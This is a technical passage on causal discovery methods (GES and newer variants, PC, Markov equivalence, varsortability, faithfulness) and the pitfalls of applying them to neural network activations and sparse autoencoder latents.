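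The proof in *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2025) makes explicit that the first step also requires the composition property: if a variable depends on a group of others, it must also depend on at least one member of the group taken singly. GES needs this because it adds one parent at a time. Faithfulness implies composition, and Gaussian distributions always have it, but on/off variables may not. Suppose latents A and B are independent and each on half the time, and latent C is on exactly when only one of them is on. Every pair of these latents is independent, so no first insertion improves the score, and GES returns an empty graph however many rows of data it has.

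In *Finding Optimal Bayesian Networks*, Chickering and Meek (2002) drop faithfulness and assume only composition. Greedy search then still finds a graph that can represent the distribution and contains no simpler graph that also can, though a simpler graph not contained in it might. This guarantee is weaker but more useful for data whose independencies no DAG matches exactly.

The theorem concerns the quality of the search's answer and, even under faithfulness, does not limit how long the search takes. Chickering and colleagues (2003) describe conditions under which learning from large samples can be efficient, but the existence of a faithful DAG is not enough to meet them.

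### Scores for activations

Gaussian BIC is a natural first choice for neurons or projections of the residual stream, which take many different values. It suits sparse autoencoder latents less well. In the earlier example, two latents each fire on 3 of 300 prompts, and a single shared prompt raises their correlation to 0.33. If each latent has the same strength whenever it fires, that one prompt gives an edge between them a gain of 14.1 under Gaussian BIC. Differences in BIC approximate the log odds between two models, so this gain corresponds to odds of more than a million to one in favor of the edge.

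Chance alone could easily produce the overlap. Two latents that fire on three random prompts each will share at least one prompt about 3% of the time. 64 such latents form 2,016 pairs, and about 60 of those would overlap by chance. The Gaussian formula goes wrong because it assigns extremely low probability to values far from the mean, and every nonzero value of a sparse latent is far from the mean.

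One remedy is to record only whether each latent is on or off. BIC then uses a table of probabilities in place of a regression. Another option is BDeu, the Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent uniform score, which averages the likelihood over all possible probability tables instead of using the best-fitting one. Its prior has the weight of N′ imaginary rows, spread evenly over all combinations of values. For an on/off variable whose parents have q combinations of values, the local score is

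s = Σ_c { ln Γ(N′/q) − ln Γ(N′/q + n_c) + Σ_v [ ln Γ(N′/2q + n_cv) − ln Γ(N′/2q) ] },

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The number n_c counts the rows with parent combination c, and n_cv counts those in which the variable also has value v.

The choice matters a great deal for the two rare latents. The gains from joining them are:

| Score | Never fire together | Share one prompt |
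|---|---|---|
| Gaussian BIC | −2.8 | 14.1 |
| BIC on on/off values | −2.8 | 0.0 |
| BDeu with N′ = 1 | −0.6 | 2.0 |
| BDeu with N′ = 10 | 4.3 | 7.9 |

When the latents share one prompt, on/off BIC gives almost the same score with or without an edge, which seems about right. BDeu with N′ = 10 adds an edge even when the latents never fire together. Its ten imaginary rows have the latent on half the time, which poorly matches a latent that fires on 1% of prompts. Giving the latent a parent splits the imaginary rows into two groups of five, so only five apply to the 297 prompts on which the parent is off. This improves the fit even though the parent carries no information. Anyone who uses BDeu on sparse latents should keep N′ small and check whether changing it changes the graph.

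On/off values also discard how strongly a latent fires, and each added parent doubles the number of parameters. A variable's fifth parent adds 16 parameters, for a BIC penalty of 49.7 at 500 rows, compared with 3.1 in the Gaussian model. Most of the 32 combinations of five rare latents would never occur in the data. A search that uses on/off values will therefore tend to miss some parents of a latent that has many.

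A nonparametric score, which assumes no particular shape for the relations between variables, would in principle suit latents better. But the consistency proof covers only curved exponential families, a class of distributions that includes linear Gaussian and multinomial models, and *Greedy equivalence search for nonparametric graphical models* (2024) notes that much less is known outside this class. Nonparametric methods are better developed for constraint-based algorithms, which need only a test of conditional independence.

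Ejaz and Bareinboim ran GES on 853 measurements of 11 signalling molecules in cells and compared the result with an accepted graph of 17 edges. The data are not linear and Gaussian. With the original values, GES missed nine edges and gave two the wrong direction. Discretising each molecule's values into low, medium and high helped slightly, since GES then made no errors of direction, but it still missed nine edges.

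### Getting stuck, and the newer variants

With finite data, a score may not be locally consistent, and GES can then stop at a local optimum, where no single change improves the graph even though a better one exists. Nazaret and Blei tested how often this happens on simulated linear Gaussian data with 10,000 rows and up to 100 variables. GES consistently returned graphs with a lower (worse) BIC than the true graph, so the failure was in the search rather than the score. It also returned too many edges, especially when variables had several parents. When variables had one parent on average, GES did about as well as the newer methods.

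More data didn't reliably make GES more accurate. With 50 variables and an average of three parents each, its accuracy fell as the sample grew beyond 10,000 rows. With 15 variables, accuracy also fell at around 10,000 rows and recovered only when the sample was at least ten times larger. Nazaret and Blei suspect that the penalty is the cause, because it shrinks relative to the fit as n grows, which lets GES insert more unneeded edges early on. Raising α helped up to a point, but GES never matched their own algorithm.

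Joseph Ramsey and colleagues introduced fast GES in 2017 to speed up the search. One insertion changes only a few edges of the CPDAG, so most of the insertions scored at one step are still available at the next with the same gain. Fast GES reuses these scores and runs in parallel. It also skips pairs of variables that are uncorrelated, but Ejaz and Bareinboim say this shortcut isn't guaranteed to lead to the right equivalence class. Nazaret and Blei found that fast GES stores only the highest-scoring insertion for each pair, so if that insertion turns out to be invalid, the algorithm has already discarded any valid ones. In their tests, fast GES was slightly less accurate than ordinary GES.

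Nazaret and Blei's algorithm, XGES, changes the order of the search. At every step it applies the best deletion that raises the score. If there is none, it tries reversals, and only then insertions. This strict priority matters because a search that always takes the largest gain will leave most deletions until the end. Deleting an edge can never raise BIC by more than the penalty for that edge, which was 3.1 in the diamond, while the smallest insertion there gained 17.0. Chickering had already tested a version of GES that considered insertions and deletions together, and found little benefit.

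When no step raises the score, XGES tries deleting each edge in turn even though this lowers the score, prevents the search from putting that edge back, and runs the search again. It keeps the new graph if the final score is higher. XGES has the same large-sample guarantee as GES. In simulations it was more accurate than GES at every density above one parent per variable, and it found more of the true edges even though it prioritizes deletions. It also ran up to ten times faster than GES, and the version without forced deletions ran up to 30 times faster. Much of that speed comes from checking whether a stored insertion is still valid only when XGES is about to apply it.

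Less Greedy Equivalence Search (LGES), by Ejaz and Bareinboim, restricts which edges the search may insert. They prove that GES keeps its large-sample guarantee if it makes any insertion that raises the score, even if another would raise it more. They also show that the highest-scoring insertion is often wrong. In a four-variable example, X₁ and Y are independent given Z, and the search has already joined Z to Y. It can next join X₁ to Z, which is correct, or X₁ to Y, which is not. The wrong edge scored higher in 31 of 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 rows each.

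For each pair of variables, LGES can usually consider several insertions, which differ in the parents included in the score comparison. If any of them lowers the score, the two variables are independent given some set of parents, so the true graph has no edge between them. The ConservativeInsert rule checks the valid insertions for a pair and drops the pair as soon as one lowers the score. A milder rule, SafeInsert, picks one DAG from the equivalence class and drops the pair if adding the arrow to that DAG lowers the score. In the example, ConservativeInsert always rejects the edge between X₁ and Y, while SafeInsert rejects it only if it picks the DAG in which Z is a parent of Y. Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that SafeInsert keeps the large-sample guarantee, but it is not yet known whether ConservativeInsert does.

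Neither rule would help with the diamond. When GES inserts the edge between A and D, no DAG in the current class has both B and C as parents of D, so no available comparison reveals the independence. Like GES, LGES would insert all six edges and rely on the deletion phase to remove the extra ones.

On simulated data, the rules reduced both errors and running time. With 150 variables, about 300 true edges and 10,000 rows, LGES with ConservativeInsert made about 30 errors, measured by structural Hamming distance, compared with about 60 for GES. Both versions of LGES were up to ten times faster than GES, which took over two hours at this size. LGES took five to six minutes for 175 variables, about 17 minutes for 250, and three and a half hours for 500. At 500 variables, ConservativeInsert made 360 errors on graphs with about 1,000 edges.

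With 100 variables and only 500 rows, the constraint-based PC algorithm averaged 47 errors, compared with 75 for LGES with ConservativeInsert and 101 for GES. PC missed more of the true edges (12 against about one) but added far fewer false ones. Tables of latents from a few hundred prompts are closer to this case than to the one with 10,000 rows, so a researcher with such a table should probably run PC as well.

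LGES can also use guesses about which edges exist. It considers the guessed edges first but inserts them only if they raise the score. With 50 variables and 1,000 rows of data, LGES with ConservativeInsert was slightly more accurate than plain GES even when every guess was wrong. A neural network's known connections could supply these guesses.

Ejaz and Bareinboim did not include XGES in their comparisons, so it is unclear whether LGES or XGES is better. Both sets of simulations also used linear relations, Gaussian noise and effects deliberately kept away from zero, which favour Gaussian BIC. On the protein data, both versions of LGES returned the same graph as GES. The number of variables is another obstacle for interpretability. The largest LGES test had 500 variables, while a single Pythia-70M autoencoder has 32,768 latents, so the first insertion would require scoring more than 500 million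 pairs.

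## Which arrow directions the data can fix

On the chain of three latents, GES returned A — B — C without arrowheads. More data would not have added any, because several DAGs over the same latents are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same independences, and get the same score. Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures, which are colliders whose parents have no edge between them. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) also credits Frydenberg with the theorem.

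### Three chains and a collider

There are four ways to put arrowheads on A — B — C:

- A → B → C
- A ← B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A → B ← C

Only A → B ← C has a collider, so the other three graphs form one equivalence class. Verma and Pearl also show this with Bayes's rule. The chain A → B → C has the parameters P(a), P(b|a) and P(c|b). Since P(a)P(b|a) = P(b)P(a|b), these determine the parameters of the fork A ← B → C, and the same step turns the fork into the reversed chain A ← B ← C. The three graphs therefore fit any dataset equally well. The collider has the parameters P(a), P(c) and P(b|a,c), which cannot be computed from the others' parameters.

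The theorem holds because the independences determine both features. If two variables have no edge between them, their combined parents d-separate them, while no set d-separates two variables that do have an edge. The independences therefore determine the skeleton. If A and C are both adjacent to B but not to each other, every set that d-separates A from C excludes B when B is a collider and includes B when it is not.

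When A and C do have an edge, no set separates them, so this test can't be used. If k latents are all connected to each other, each ordering of them gives a different DAG, with arrows running from earlier to later latents. None of these DAGs has a v-structure, so they are all equivalent. Their equivalence class has k! members, which is six for three latents and 3,628,800 for ten. Ten latents in an undirected chain allow only ten DAGs, one for each latent where the arrows can start. Ambiguity is therefore worst in dense clusters of related features.

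### How to read a CPDAG

A CPDAG has an arrow only where every DAG in the class agrees on the direction, so an undirected edge means that the DAGs differ on its direction. It does not mean that the two variables influence each other or that a larger sample would determine the direction.

The directions of the undirected edges also depend on one another. In the diamond example, GES returned B → D ← C, with undirected edges from A to B and from A to C. Those two edges can be directed in four ways, but B → A ← C would create a new v-structure, so the equivalence class has three members. B and C affect D in all three. A affects both B and C in one member, while in the other two either B affects C through A or C affects B through A.

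To draw a CPDAG, one starts with the skeleton, puts in the arrows of the v-structures, and then works out which other arrows follow. Meek (1995), in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*, gave four rules for the last step:

1. If A → B — C, and A and C have no edge, orient B → C. The opposite arrow would create a new v-structure.
2. If A → B → C and A — C, orient A → C. The opposite arrow would close a loop.
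3. If A has undirected edges to B, C and D, and C → B ← D with no edge between C and D, orient A → B. With B → A instead, avoiding loops would require C → A ← D, a new v-structure.
4. If A has undirected edges to B and D, D → C → B, A and C have an edge, and B and D have none, orient A → B. With B → A instead, rule 1 would give A → D and close the loop A → D → C → B → A.

Meek proved that the first three rules find every arrow that follows from the v-structures. The fourth rule is needed when a researcher adds knowledge from outside the data.

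Rule 1 can orient many edges from a single collider. If B is a collider and an undirected path of latents B — D — E — F starts there, the rule orients the whole path as B → D → E → F. But if a small sample makes B look like a collider when it isn't, none of the arrows along that path is justified.

### Why one DAG misleads

Meek also describes how to turn a class into a single DAG. One orients any undirected edge either way, applies the rules, and repeats until no undirected edge remains. The result is always a member of the class and has the same BIC as every other member. But the choices are arbitrary, and in software they may depend on the order of the columns. Readers who see only the DAG cannot tell which arrows come from these choices and which the data support.

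The choice of DAG changes the predicted effect of an intervention. In the chain of three latents, with correlations of 0.6 and 0.5, raising A by one standard deviation raises C by 0.3 if the true graph is A → B → C. In the other two DAGs in the class, it has no effect on C. *Do we become wiser with time?* (Bang and Didelez, 2023) discusses IDA, an algorithm that estimates an effect separately for each DAG in the class. Here it would give 0.3, 0 and 0. Researchers who want to publish a graph of latents can report the CPDAG together with the range of estimated effects.

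### Layer order as background knowledge

The order of a neural network's layers fixes some arrow directions without any data, because a later layer cannot affect an earlier one in the same forward pass. Bang and Didelez study this kind of knowledge by assigning each variable to a tier and allowing no arrow from a later tier to an earlier one. Their examples come from epidemiology, where each wave of a long-running study is a tier. In a transformer, each layer is a tier, and a GPT-2 layer can be split further into separate tiers for its attention heads and its MLP.

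Tiers orient every edge between layers. If ten mutually connected latents come from two layers, five from each, the number of possible DAGs drops from 10! = 3,628,800 to 5! × 5! = 14,400. If each comes from a different layer, only one DAG remains.

Tiers can orient edges within a layer, but only indirectly. Bang and Didelez prove that once the edges between tiers have arrows, Meek's first rule finds every other arrow direction that follows. In one of their examples, the data alone orient two of seven edges. Tiers orient two more, and the first rule then orients another two, both between variables in the same tier.

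Those extra arrows are useful to epidemiologists, but in a network they should raise suspicion because latents read from the same layer cannot affect each other. Suppose A is in layer 3, B and C are in layer 6, and the skeleton is A — B — C with no collider. The tiers give A → B, and the first rule then gives B → C, which is impossible. As noted earlier, B may be a proxy for a layer-5 variable. A researcher could forbid edges within layers, but the graph would then imply that B and C are independent given their parents, which the data contradict.

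Bang and Didelez also ran simulations on 6,000 random DAGs of 25 variables. Splitting the early variables into finer tiers oriented more edges than splitting the late ones equally finely, and tiers helped more in sparse graphs than in dense ones. Finer early tiers help more because the first rule spreads directions forward. This advantage matters less when the layer of every latent is known, because layer order then fixes the direction of every edge between layers and the rule can add only the suspicious arrows within layers.

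Tiers also don't establish that an edge is causal. They only exclude arrows from later layers to earlier ones, so an edge between a layer-3 latent and a layer-9 latent will point from layer 3 to layer 9 even if both merely respond to the same word. Running the search once without tiers is therefore worthwhile. If the resulting CPDAG has arrows from later layers to earlier ones, either an assumption has failed or the sample is too small, and imposing tiers from the start would have hidden the problem.

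### Directions from interventions

Setting a variable removes the arrows into it. Ejaz and Bareinboim use this to define a finer equivalence, following Alain Hauser and Peter Bühlmann. Two DAGs are equivalent under a set of interventions if they are Markov equivalent and, after each intervention removes its arrows, still have the same skeleton. For A — B — C, the remaining edges are:

| DAG | After setting A | After setting B |
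|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | A — B, B — C | B — C |
| A ← B → C | B — C | A — B, B — C |
| A ← B ← C | B — C | A — B |

Intervening on B distinguishes all three DAGs. Intervening on A identifies A → B → C but cannot distinguish the other two, since A has no effect on B or C in either one.

*Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) uses the Verma and Pearl theorem to reach the same kind of result. It adds a variable to the graph for each intervention, with arrows to the variables it targets, and then compares skeletons and v-structures as before. If an experimenter sets B, then B is a collider between A and the added variable when the truth is A → B, but not when it is B → A.

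Greedy interventional equivalence search (GIES; Hauser and Bühlmann, 2012) extends GES to data of this kind. Ejaz and Bareinboim report that GIES does not always reach the correct class, even with unlimited data. Their own procedure, I-Orient, first learns the ordinary equivalence class and then considers each undirected edge X — Y. Using the rows where an experimenter set X but not Y, it draws X → Y if adding X as a parent of Y raises the score, and Y → X if adding it lowers the score. It then applies Meek's rules to orient any other edges that follow from each new direction.

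Ejaz and Bareinboim proved that I-Orient finds the correct interventional class in the limit of infinite data, provided the ordinary class is correct. They tested it on simulated data with 10,000 ordinary rows, one intervention for every ten variables, and 1,000 rows per intervention. LGES followed by I-Orient ran up to ten times faster than GIES and, with ConservativeInsert, was about as accurate. I-Orient cannot repair a wrong skeleton because it uses the interventions only after the search has finished.

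I-Orient could misdirect edges between activations because it treats the absence of an effect as evidence for the opposite arrow. With 1,000 rows and Gaussian BIC, it would miss an effect of X on Y if their correlation were below about 0.083, and would then draw Y → X. For two latents in the same layer, setting either one leaves the other unchanged, so the arrow would point at whichever latent the experimenter set. If the experimenter zeroed a latent on every prompt, every edge that I-Orient tested this way would point at that latent, because a constant cannot help predict anything. The experimenter would instead have to set the latent to different values at random.

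In ordinary causal discovery, interventions are most informative when they target variables in the largest undirected clusters. Bang and Didelez cite this result and contrast it with tiers, which leave clusters inside a single tier unresolved. In a forward pass, layer order already gives the direction of any real effect between layers, and variables within a layer don't affect each other. Interventions are therefore more useful for testing whether an edge is causal at all than for finding its direction.

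### Directions from the noise

Under stronger assumptions, observational data can distinguish even Markov-equivalent DAGs. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) summarises the main results. The whole DAG is identifiable if the relations are linear, the noise is additive and non-Gaussian, faithfulness holds and no common cause is missing. It can also be identifiable if the relations are nonlinear with additive noise, or linear with Gaussian noise whose variances are equal or known.

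A small example shows how non-Gaussian noise can fix an arrow's direction. Let A and N be independent variables, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let B = A + N. Regressing B on A leaves the residual N, which is independent of A. Regressing A on B gives a slope of 1/2 and leaves the residual (A − N)/2, which is 0 when B is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when B is 0. This residual is uncorrelated with B but not independent of it, so B → A cannot be a linear model with independent noise. If A and N were Gaussian, the residual would also be independent of B, and both directions would fit such a model.

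Sparse latents suit this approach in being far from Gaussian, but they may not meet its assumption of independent noise. In a network, the part of latent B that latent A does not explain comes from other components, which respond to the same text as A. There is therefore little reason to expect that part to be independent of A, and the same problem arises with A and B swapped. Clipping at zero also makes the relation between latents nonlinear in a way that additive noise does not describe.

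Equal noise variances work differently. If B = wA + N, and N has the same variance as A, then B must have a larger variance than A, because it adds w² times A's variance to its own noise. The variable with less variance is therefore the cause. A method that chooses the direction with the smaller total squared error makes this comparison implicitly:

error(A → B) − error(B → A) = r² (Var A − Var B),

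where r is their correlation. The result depends on units. Multiplying A by a large enough constant reverses the arrow, although nothing about the causes has changed.

### Varsortability and the scale of activations

Reisach and colleagues showed that differences in variance between variables can largely determine results on benchmarks for causal discovery algorithms. They define varsortability as the share of directed paths whose start variable has less variance than their end variable. Paths with the same start, end and length count once, and ties in variance count half. A value of 1 means that sorting variables by increasing variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 is the value expected by chance.

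In typical simulations, variance accumulates along the arrows. Researchers often draw the weights at random with sizes between 0.5 and 2, so two thirds of them exceed 1 and amplify the cause. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in the linear simulations of Reisach and colleagues. Their deliberately simple baseline, sortnregress, sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on those before it, with a sparsity penalty to drop weak edges. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two algorithms that optimise all edge weights together by gradient descent while penalising or forbidding loops.

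Standardising the data, by rescaling every column to variance 1, lowered varsortability to 0.5. NOTEARS and the equal-variance version of GOLEM then performed much worse, and neither recovered the true DAG or its equivalence class. The version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise variances improved. Its first optimisation steps tend to favour arrows towards low-variance variables, which is usually the wrong direction in these simulations. On real measurements of signalling proteins, varsortability was only 0.57, and no algorithm was consistently better.

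Rescaling a column does not change partial correlations, so it does not affect PC with partial correlation tests or GES with Gaussian BIC, whose score gains depend only on those correlations.

Activations can show the same pattern as the simulations, because each layer adds to the residual stream. In a simplified case from *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025), L layers each add an independent vector of length 1, and the expected squared length of the stream is L. A later layer then has to add a vector of length about √L to have much influence, which makes the stream grow faster. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), the stream also grows when new contributions point in the same direction as the existing vector.

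Suppose a latent in layer 3 and another in layer 12 both respond to the topic of the text but do not affect each other. Their correlation is 0.5, and their variances are 1 and 4, following the simplified assumption that variance grows in proportion to layer number. The total squared error is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4 for an arrow from layer 3 to layer 12, and 4 + 0.75 = 4.75 for the reverse arrow, so a method that minimises squared error would choose the forward arrow. After standardising, both errors are 1.75, and the method has no basis for choosing a direction. A graph whose arrows nearly all run from early layers to late ones can therefore look like a successful recovery of the network's structure when the method may have recovered only the layer order, which is already known from the code.

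How closely variance follows depth depends on the model and on where the researcher reads the activations. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that activation norms vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and reading points. Its developers divided the activations at each point by a constant before training the autoencoders. *LayerRoPE* (2026) measured the variance of the residual stream after every layer in models of 368 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In the larger model, the design proposed in the paper ended with four times the variance of a standard design and 14 times that of a design meant to limit variance growth. Attention and MLP blocks normalise what they read from the stream. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) shows that this keeps the variance of their inputs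 roughly constant across layers, so variables read after normalisation should carry much less information about depth.

A residual stream can also have a large norm without varying much across inputs. According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), a few entries can be so large that they dominate the norm while hardly changing from one input to the next. Researchers should therefore compute the variance of each column and check whether it rises with layer number.

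Among latents from a single layer, variance depends on how often and how strongly each latent fires. A latent that fires with strength 1 has a variance of about 0.01 if it fires on 1% of prompts and 0.21 if it fires on 30%. A method that exploits variance would tend to draw arrows from rare latents to common ones. In the single-layer graphs of Meherab and colleagues, such arrows would not reflect the order of computation.

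Standardising removes the differences in variance, but not every trace of the order in which a simulation generated its variables. In a chain of four variables, where the first has variance 1 and each later one equals the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlations between neighbours rise along the chain from 0.71 to 0.82 and 0.87, and standardising does not change them. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) reports that in many simulations R², the share of a variable's variance that all the other variables can explain, also tends to increase along the causal order. Sorting by R² instead of variance matched or beat established algorithms on common benchmarks, even after standardising.

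Whether real data have this property is an open question. The residual stream roughly resembles that chain, since each layer adds something to what came before, so correlations between neighbouring layers could reveal depth even in standardised activations. Two baselines sort the latents, one by variance and the other by R², and then regress each latent on its predecessors. Both take little compute. If either baseline yields the same arrows as a more elaborate method, the elaborate method's result adds no evidence about direction.

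## Faithfulness and hidden common causes inside a network

An edge must be real before its direction can be correct, and the evidence for an edge depends on faithfulness and causal sufficiency. Statisticians developed both assumptions for systems such as economies and human bodies, where each variable has some random variation of its own. Activations in a network normally have no such variation, because the network computes them from the prompt by fixed arithmetic, so the same prompt always gives the same values.

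### When one feature determines another

Suppose the true graph is X → Y → Z and Y is an exact function of X. Once X is known, Y adds no information about Z, so Y and Z are independent given X. The graph does not imply this independence, because conditioning on X does not block the arrow from Y to Z. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) describe the general case in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*. When some relations are deterministic, d-separation remains sound but is no longer complete, meaning that every independence it predicts still holds but the data contain others.

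*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) explains how the PC algorithm fails in this case. PC removes the edge between Y and Z because they are independent given X. It also correctly removes the edge between X and Z, because they are independent given Y. This leaves Z with no edges, even though it depends on both X and Y. More data would not help, because both independences are exact.

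If the relation is linear, the calculations also fail. Let Y be a positive multiple of X. Then ρ_XY = 1 and ρ_YZ = ρ_XZ, so the formula for the partial correlation of Y and Z given X gives 0/0. The covariance matrix is singular, so it has no inverse, and software that computes partial correlations by inverting it will fail or return rounding error. Regressing Y on X also leaves a residual variance of zero, which makes the term −(n/2) ln σ² in Gaussian BIC infinite. Every graph that joins X to Y then has an infinite score, and the search cannot compare them.

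Adding a small constant to the variance keeps the score finite. With 500 rows, variables of variance 1 and a constant of 10⁻⁸, adding the edge between X and Y raises the score by about 4,602. Joining Z to X or to Y would raise the score equally, so GES picks one of these edges arbitrarily. It leaves out the other because adding it would not raise the score further. Unlike PC, GES therefore keeps Z connected to the graph.

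When functions are nonlinear, a linear test can keep a correct edge that a more flexible test would remove. Let X be a standard normal variable, let Y equal X when X is positive and zero otherwise, and let Z be Y plus standard normal noise. X determines Y exactly, but a straight line through X explains only 73% of the variance of Y, and a linear method treats the rest as noise. The partial correlation of Y and Z given X is then about 0.29, so the linear test keeps the edge between Y and Z. A test that allows curved relations would account for all of the variance of Y using X and remove the edge.

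Exact relations are easy to create by accident. The residual stream after an MLP equals the stream before it plus the MLP's output, so projecting all three onto the same direction gives three columns, one of which is the sum of the other two. Exact relations also hold among the neurons of an MLP. In GPT-2 small, the pre-activations of all 3,072 neurons in a layer are linear functions of the same 768 numbers, so their covariance matrix has a rank of at most 768 and is singular however many prompts the table contains.

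### Unmeasured units as noise

One reply to the problem of determinism is that most tables contain only a small share of a network's units. If Y depends on both X and unrecorded units, X alone does not determine Y. The unrecorded units vary from prompt to prompt, so their contribution to Y looks like noise.

Causal discovery also needs the noise in different variables to be independent. An omitted unit that feeds two measured variables is a hidden common cause, and this happens often because every later component can read the residual stream. Suppose an omitted feature has a correlation of 0.5 with each of two later latents that don't affect each other. The two latents then have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, and with 500 rows, adding a false edge between them would improve the Gaussian BIC score by 13.0.

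How well the reply works depends on how many omitted inputs there are and whether a few dominate. In a simplified case, features don't affect each other and get all their variation from the same 100 omitted inputs, which are independent and equally strong. Each input raises or lowers each feature at random. The correlation between two features is typically about 0.1 in size, and it exceeds 0.11, the level at which GES would join them given 500 rows, for about 27% of pairs, or roughly 550 of the 2,016 pairs among 64 features. With 10,000 omitted inputs, the typical correlation would drop to 0.01 and almost no pair would exceed the threshold.

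Many small influences behave much like independent noise, but the language or topic of a text can shift hundreds of features together. Measuring more units reduces the number of hidden causes but brings the data closer to exact determinism.

### Reconstruction error and the prompt

A sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce part of each activation vector x, but the rest of the network receives the whole vector, including this error. Yin and colleagues list the error, along with the residual stream, among the reasons why causal sufficiency holds only approximately. The error depends on the same prompt as the latents, so it may well be correlated with them, and it can influence many later latents at once.

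A researcher could add the error to the table, which for Pythia-70M means 512 more columns for each autoencoder. But this brings back the problem of determinism, because the error and the full set of latents together determine x exactly, and therefore also determine the output of any later step that reads only x, such as the next MLP if no attention comes in between.

The prompt is the most general hidden cause, since every activation depends on it. Günther and colleagues propose a general method for a similar problem. Their example is river runoff from several catchments, which differ in altitude and other properties that may be unrecorded. The method pools the datasets and adds a variable that labels each row's dataset. Conditioning on this label removes the influence of anything constant within a dataset. With a partial correlation test, this amounts to subtracting each dataset's mean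 from its rows.

The same could be done with groups of prompts. Suppose half the prompts concern cooking and half concern law, and two latents both average 1 on cooking prompts and 0 on legal ones. Within each topic, the latents vary independently, each with a variance of 0.25. Their correlation is 0.5 across all prompts but zero after subtracting the topic means. The comparison within groups by Guo and colleagues, described earlier, follows the same logic.

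Subtracting each label's mean cannot remove the effects of hidden causes that vary within a group, such as an omitted attention head that responds differently to each cooking prompt. Finer labels remove more of these effects, but if every row is a separate prompt with its own label, subtracting the means leaves only zeros. Labels also introduce deterministic relationships, because a dataset's label determines its recorded properties, such as altitude. Günther and colleagues get around this by testing how the recorded properties relate to the other variables before bringing in the label.

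### Effects that cancel

Faithfulness can also fail without determinism. Suppose that A raises B by 0.8, B changes C by −0.5, and A also changes C directly by 0.4, with all variables scaled to variance 1. The total effect of A on C is

0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.4 = 0,

so A and C are uncorrelated although A affects C along two paths.

PC removes the edge between A and C as soon as it finds them uncorrelated. This leaves A — B — C, and because PC separated A from C without conditioning on B, it makes B a collider (A → B ← C). The result lacks the true edge between A and C and reverses another edge. GES makes the same mistake. With 500 rows, it first joins A to B. Treating C as a second cause of B then raises the score by 20.5, compared with 5.1 for treating C as an effect of B. An exhaustive search would also choose the collider, because it fits the correlations perfectly with one edge fewer than the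 true graph.

Some cancellations make PC's output contradict its own test results. In an example from *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025), X affects Y both directly and through a chain X → Z → W → Y, and the two effects cancel. PC drops the direct edge but keeps the chain, so its output implies that X and Y are dependent, although its test found them independent. The paper proposes a score that counts such disagreements between an algorithm's tests and its output. The score needs no additional tests or knowledge of the true graph, but it would not detect the cancellation among A, B and C, where the collider agrees with every test.

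Layer order would reveal the error if A, B and C came from successive layers, because the arrow from C to B would run backwards. Layer order can also prevent the error. *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) points out that when the order of the variables is known, it only remains to check whether each edge's weight is zero, and faithfulness is no longer an issue. Regressing C on both A and B gives weights of 0.4 and −0.5, which reveals both edges. A version of GES that allows only arrows towards later layers would also recover them, adding B → C for a gain of 5.1 and then A → C for a gain of 12.2. Using layer order only to orient the edges that PC has kept would not recover the edge between A and C, because PC has already deleted it.

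Language models contain components that work against each other. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that call for a name mentioned earlier. Some attention heads raised the score of the correct name, others lowered it, and backup heads took over when the researchers switched off the main ones. The opposing heads are more relevant to faithfulness because they act while the model runs normally, whereas backup heads mostly weaken the measured effect of an intervention. However, the model still tends to choose the right name, so the opposing heads cancel the others only partly. They show that opposing paths exist, but not that correlations vanish as a result.

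The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the weights of a linear Gaussian model come from any continuous distribution, as *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) explains. This defence is weaker for a trained network, because training adjusts the weights together and may favour weights that cancel. Normalisation also makes some effects oppose each other. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so a feature that adds to the stream's length shrinks everything else that the next component reads.

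### Effects that nearly cancel

Even if exact cancellation never happens, a sample can be too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.001 from zero. Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes defined strong faithfulness to address this. It requires every partial correlation that the graph does not set to zero to exceed some threshold λ in absolute value. Under ordinary faithfulness, PC will be right about any particular graph given enough data, but no single sample size is enough for all graphs. Under strong faithfulness, one is. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* argues that assumptions of this strength are close to necessary unless the researcher has substantial background knowledge. In a neural network, the order of the layers is background knowledge of this kind.

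Uhler and colleagues calculated how often strong faithfulness fails in linear Gaussian models with edge weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and noise of variance 1 on every variable. Each partial correlation is zero along some surface in the space of weights. Strong faithfulness also fails close to these surfaces, in regions that have volume even though the surfaces have none. Larger or denser graphs have more surfaces with stronger curvature.

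For a tree of p variables, strong faithfulness fails for at least a share 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1) of all weights. For a graph whose skeleton is a single ring, the exponent rises to p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2. For one cause that acts on one effect through p − 2 parallel intermediaries, it is (p − 2)(2^(p−3) + 1), because the number of sets on which one can condition doubles with each additional variable. With ten variables, these lower bounds are:

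| Graph | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 9% | 61% |
| Single ring | 37% | 99% |
| Eight parallel intermediaries | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

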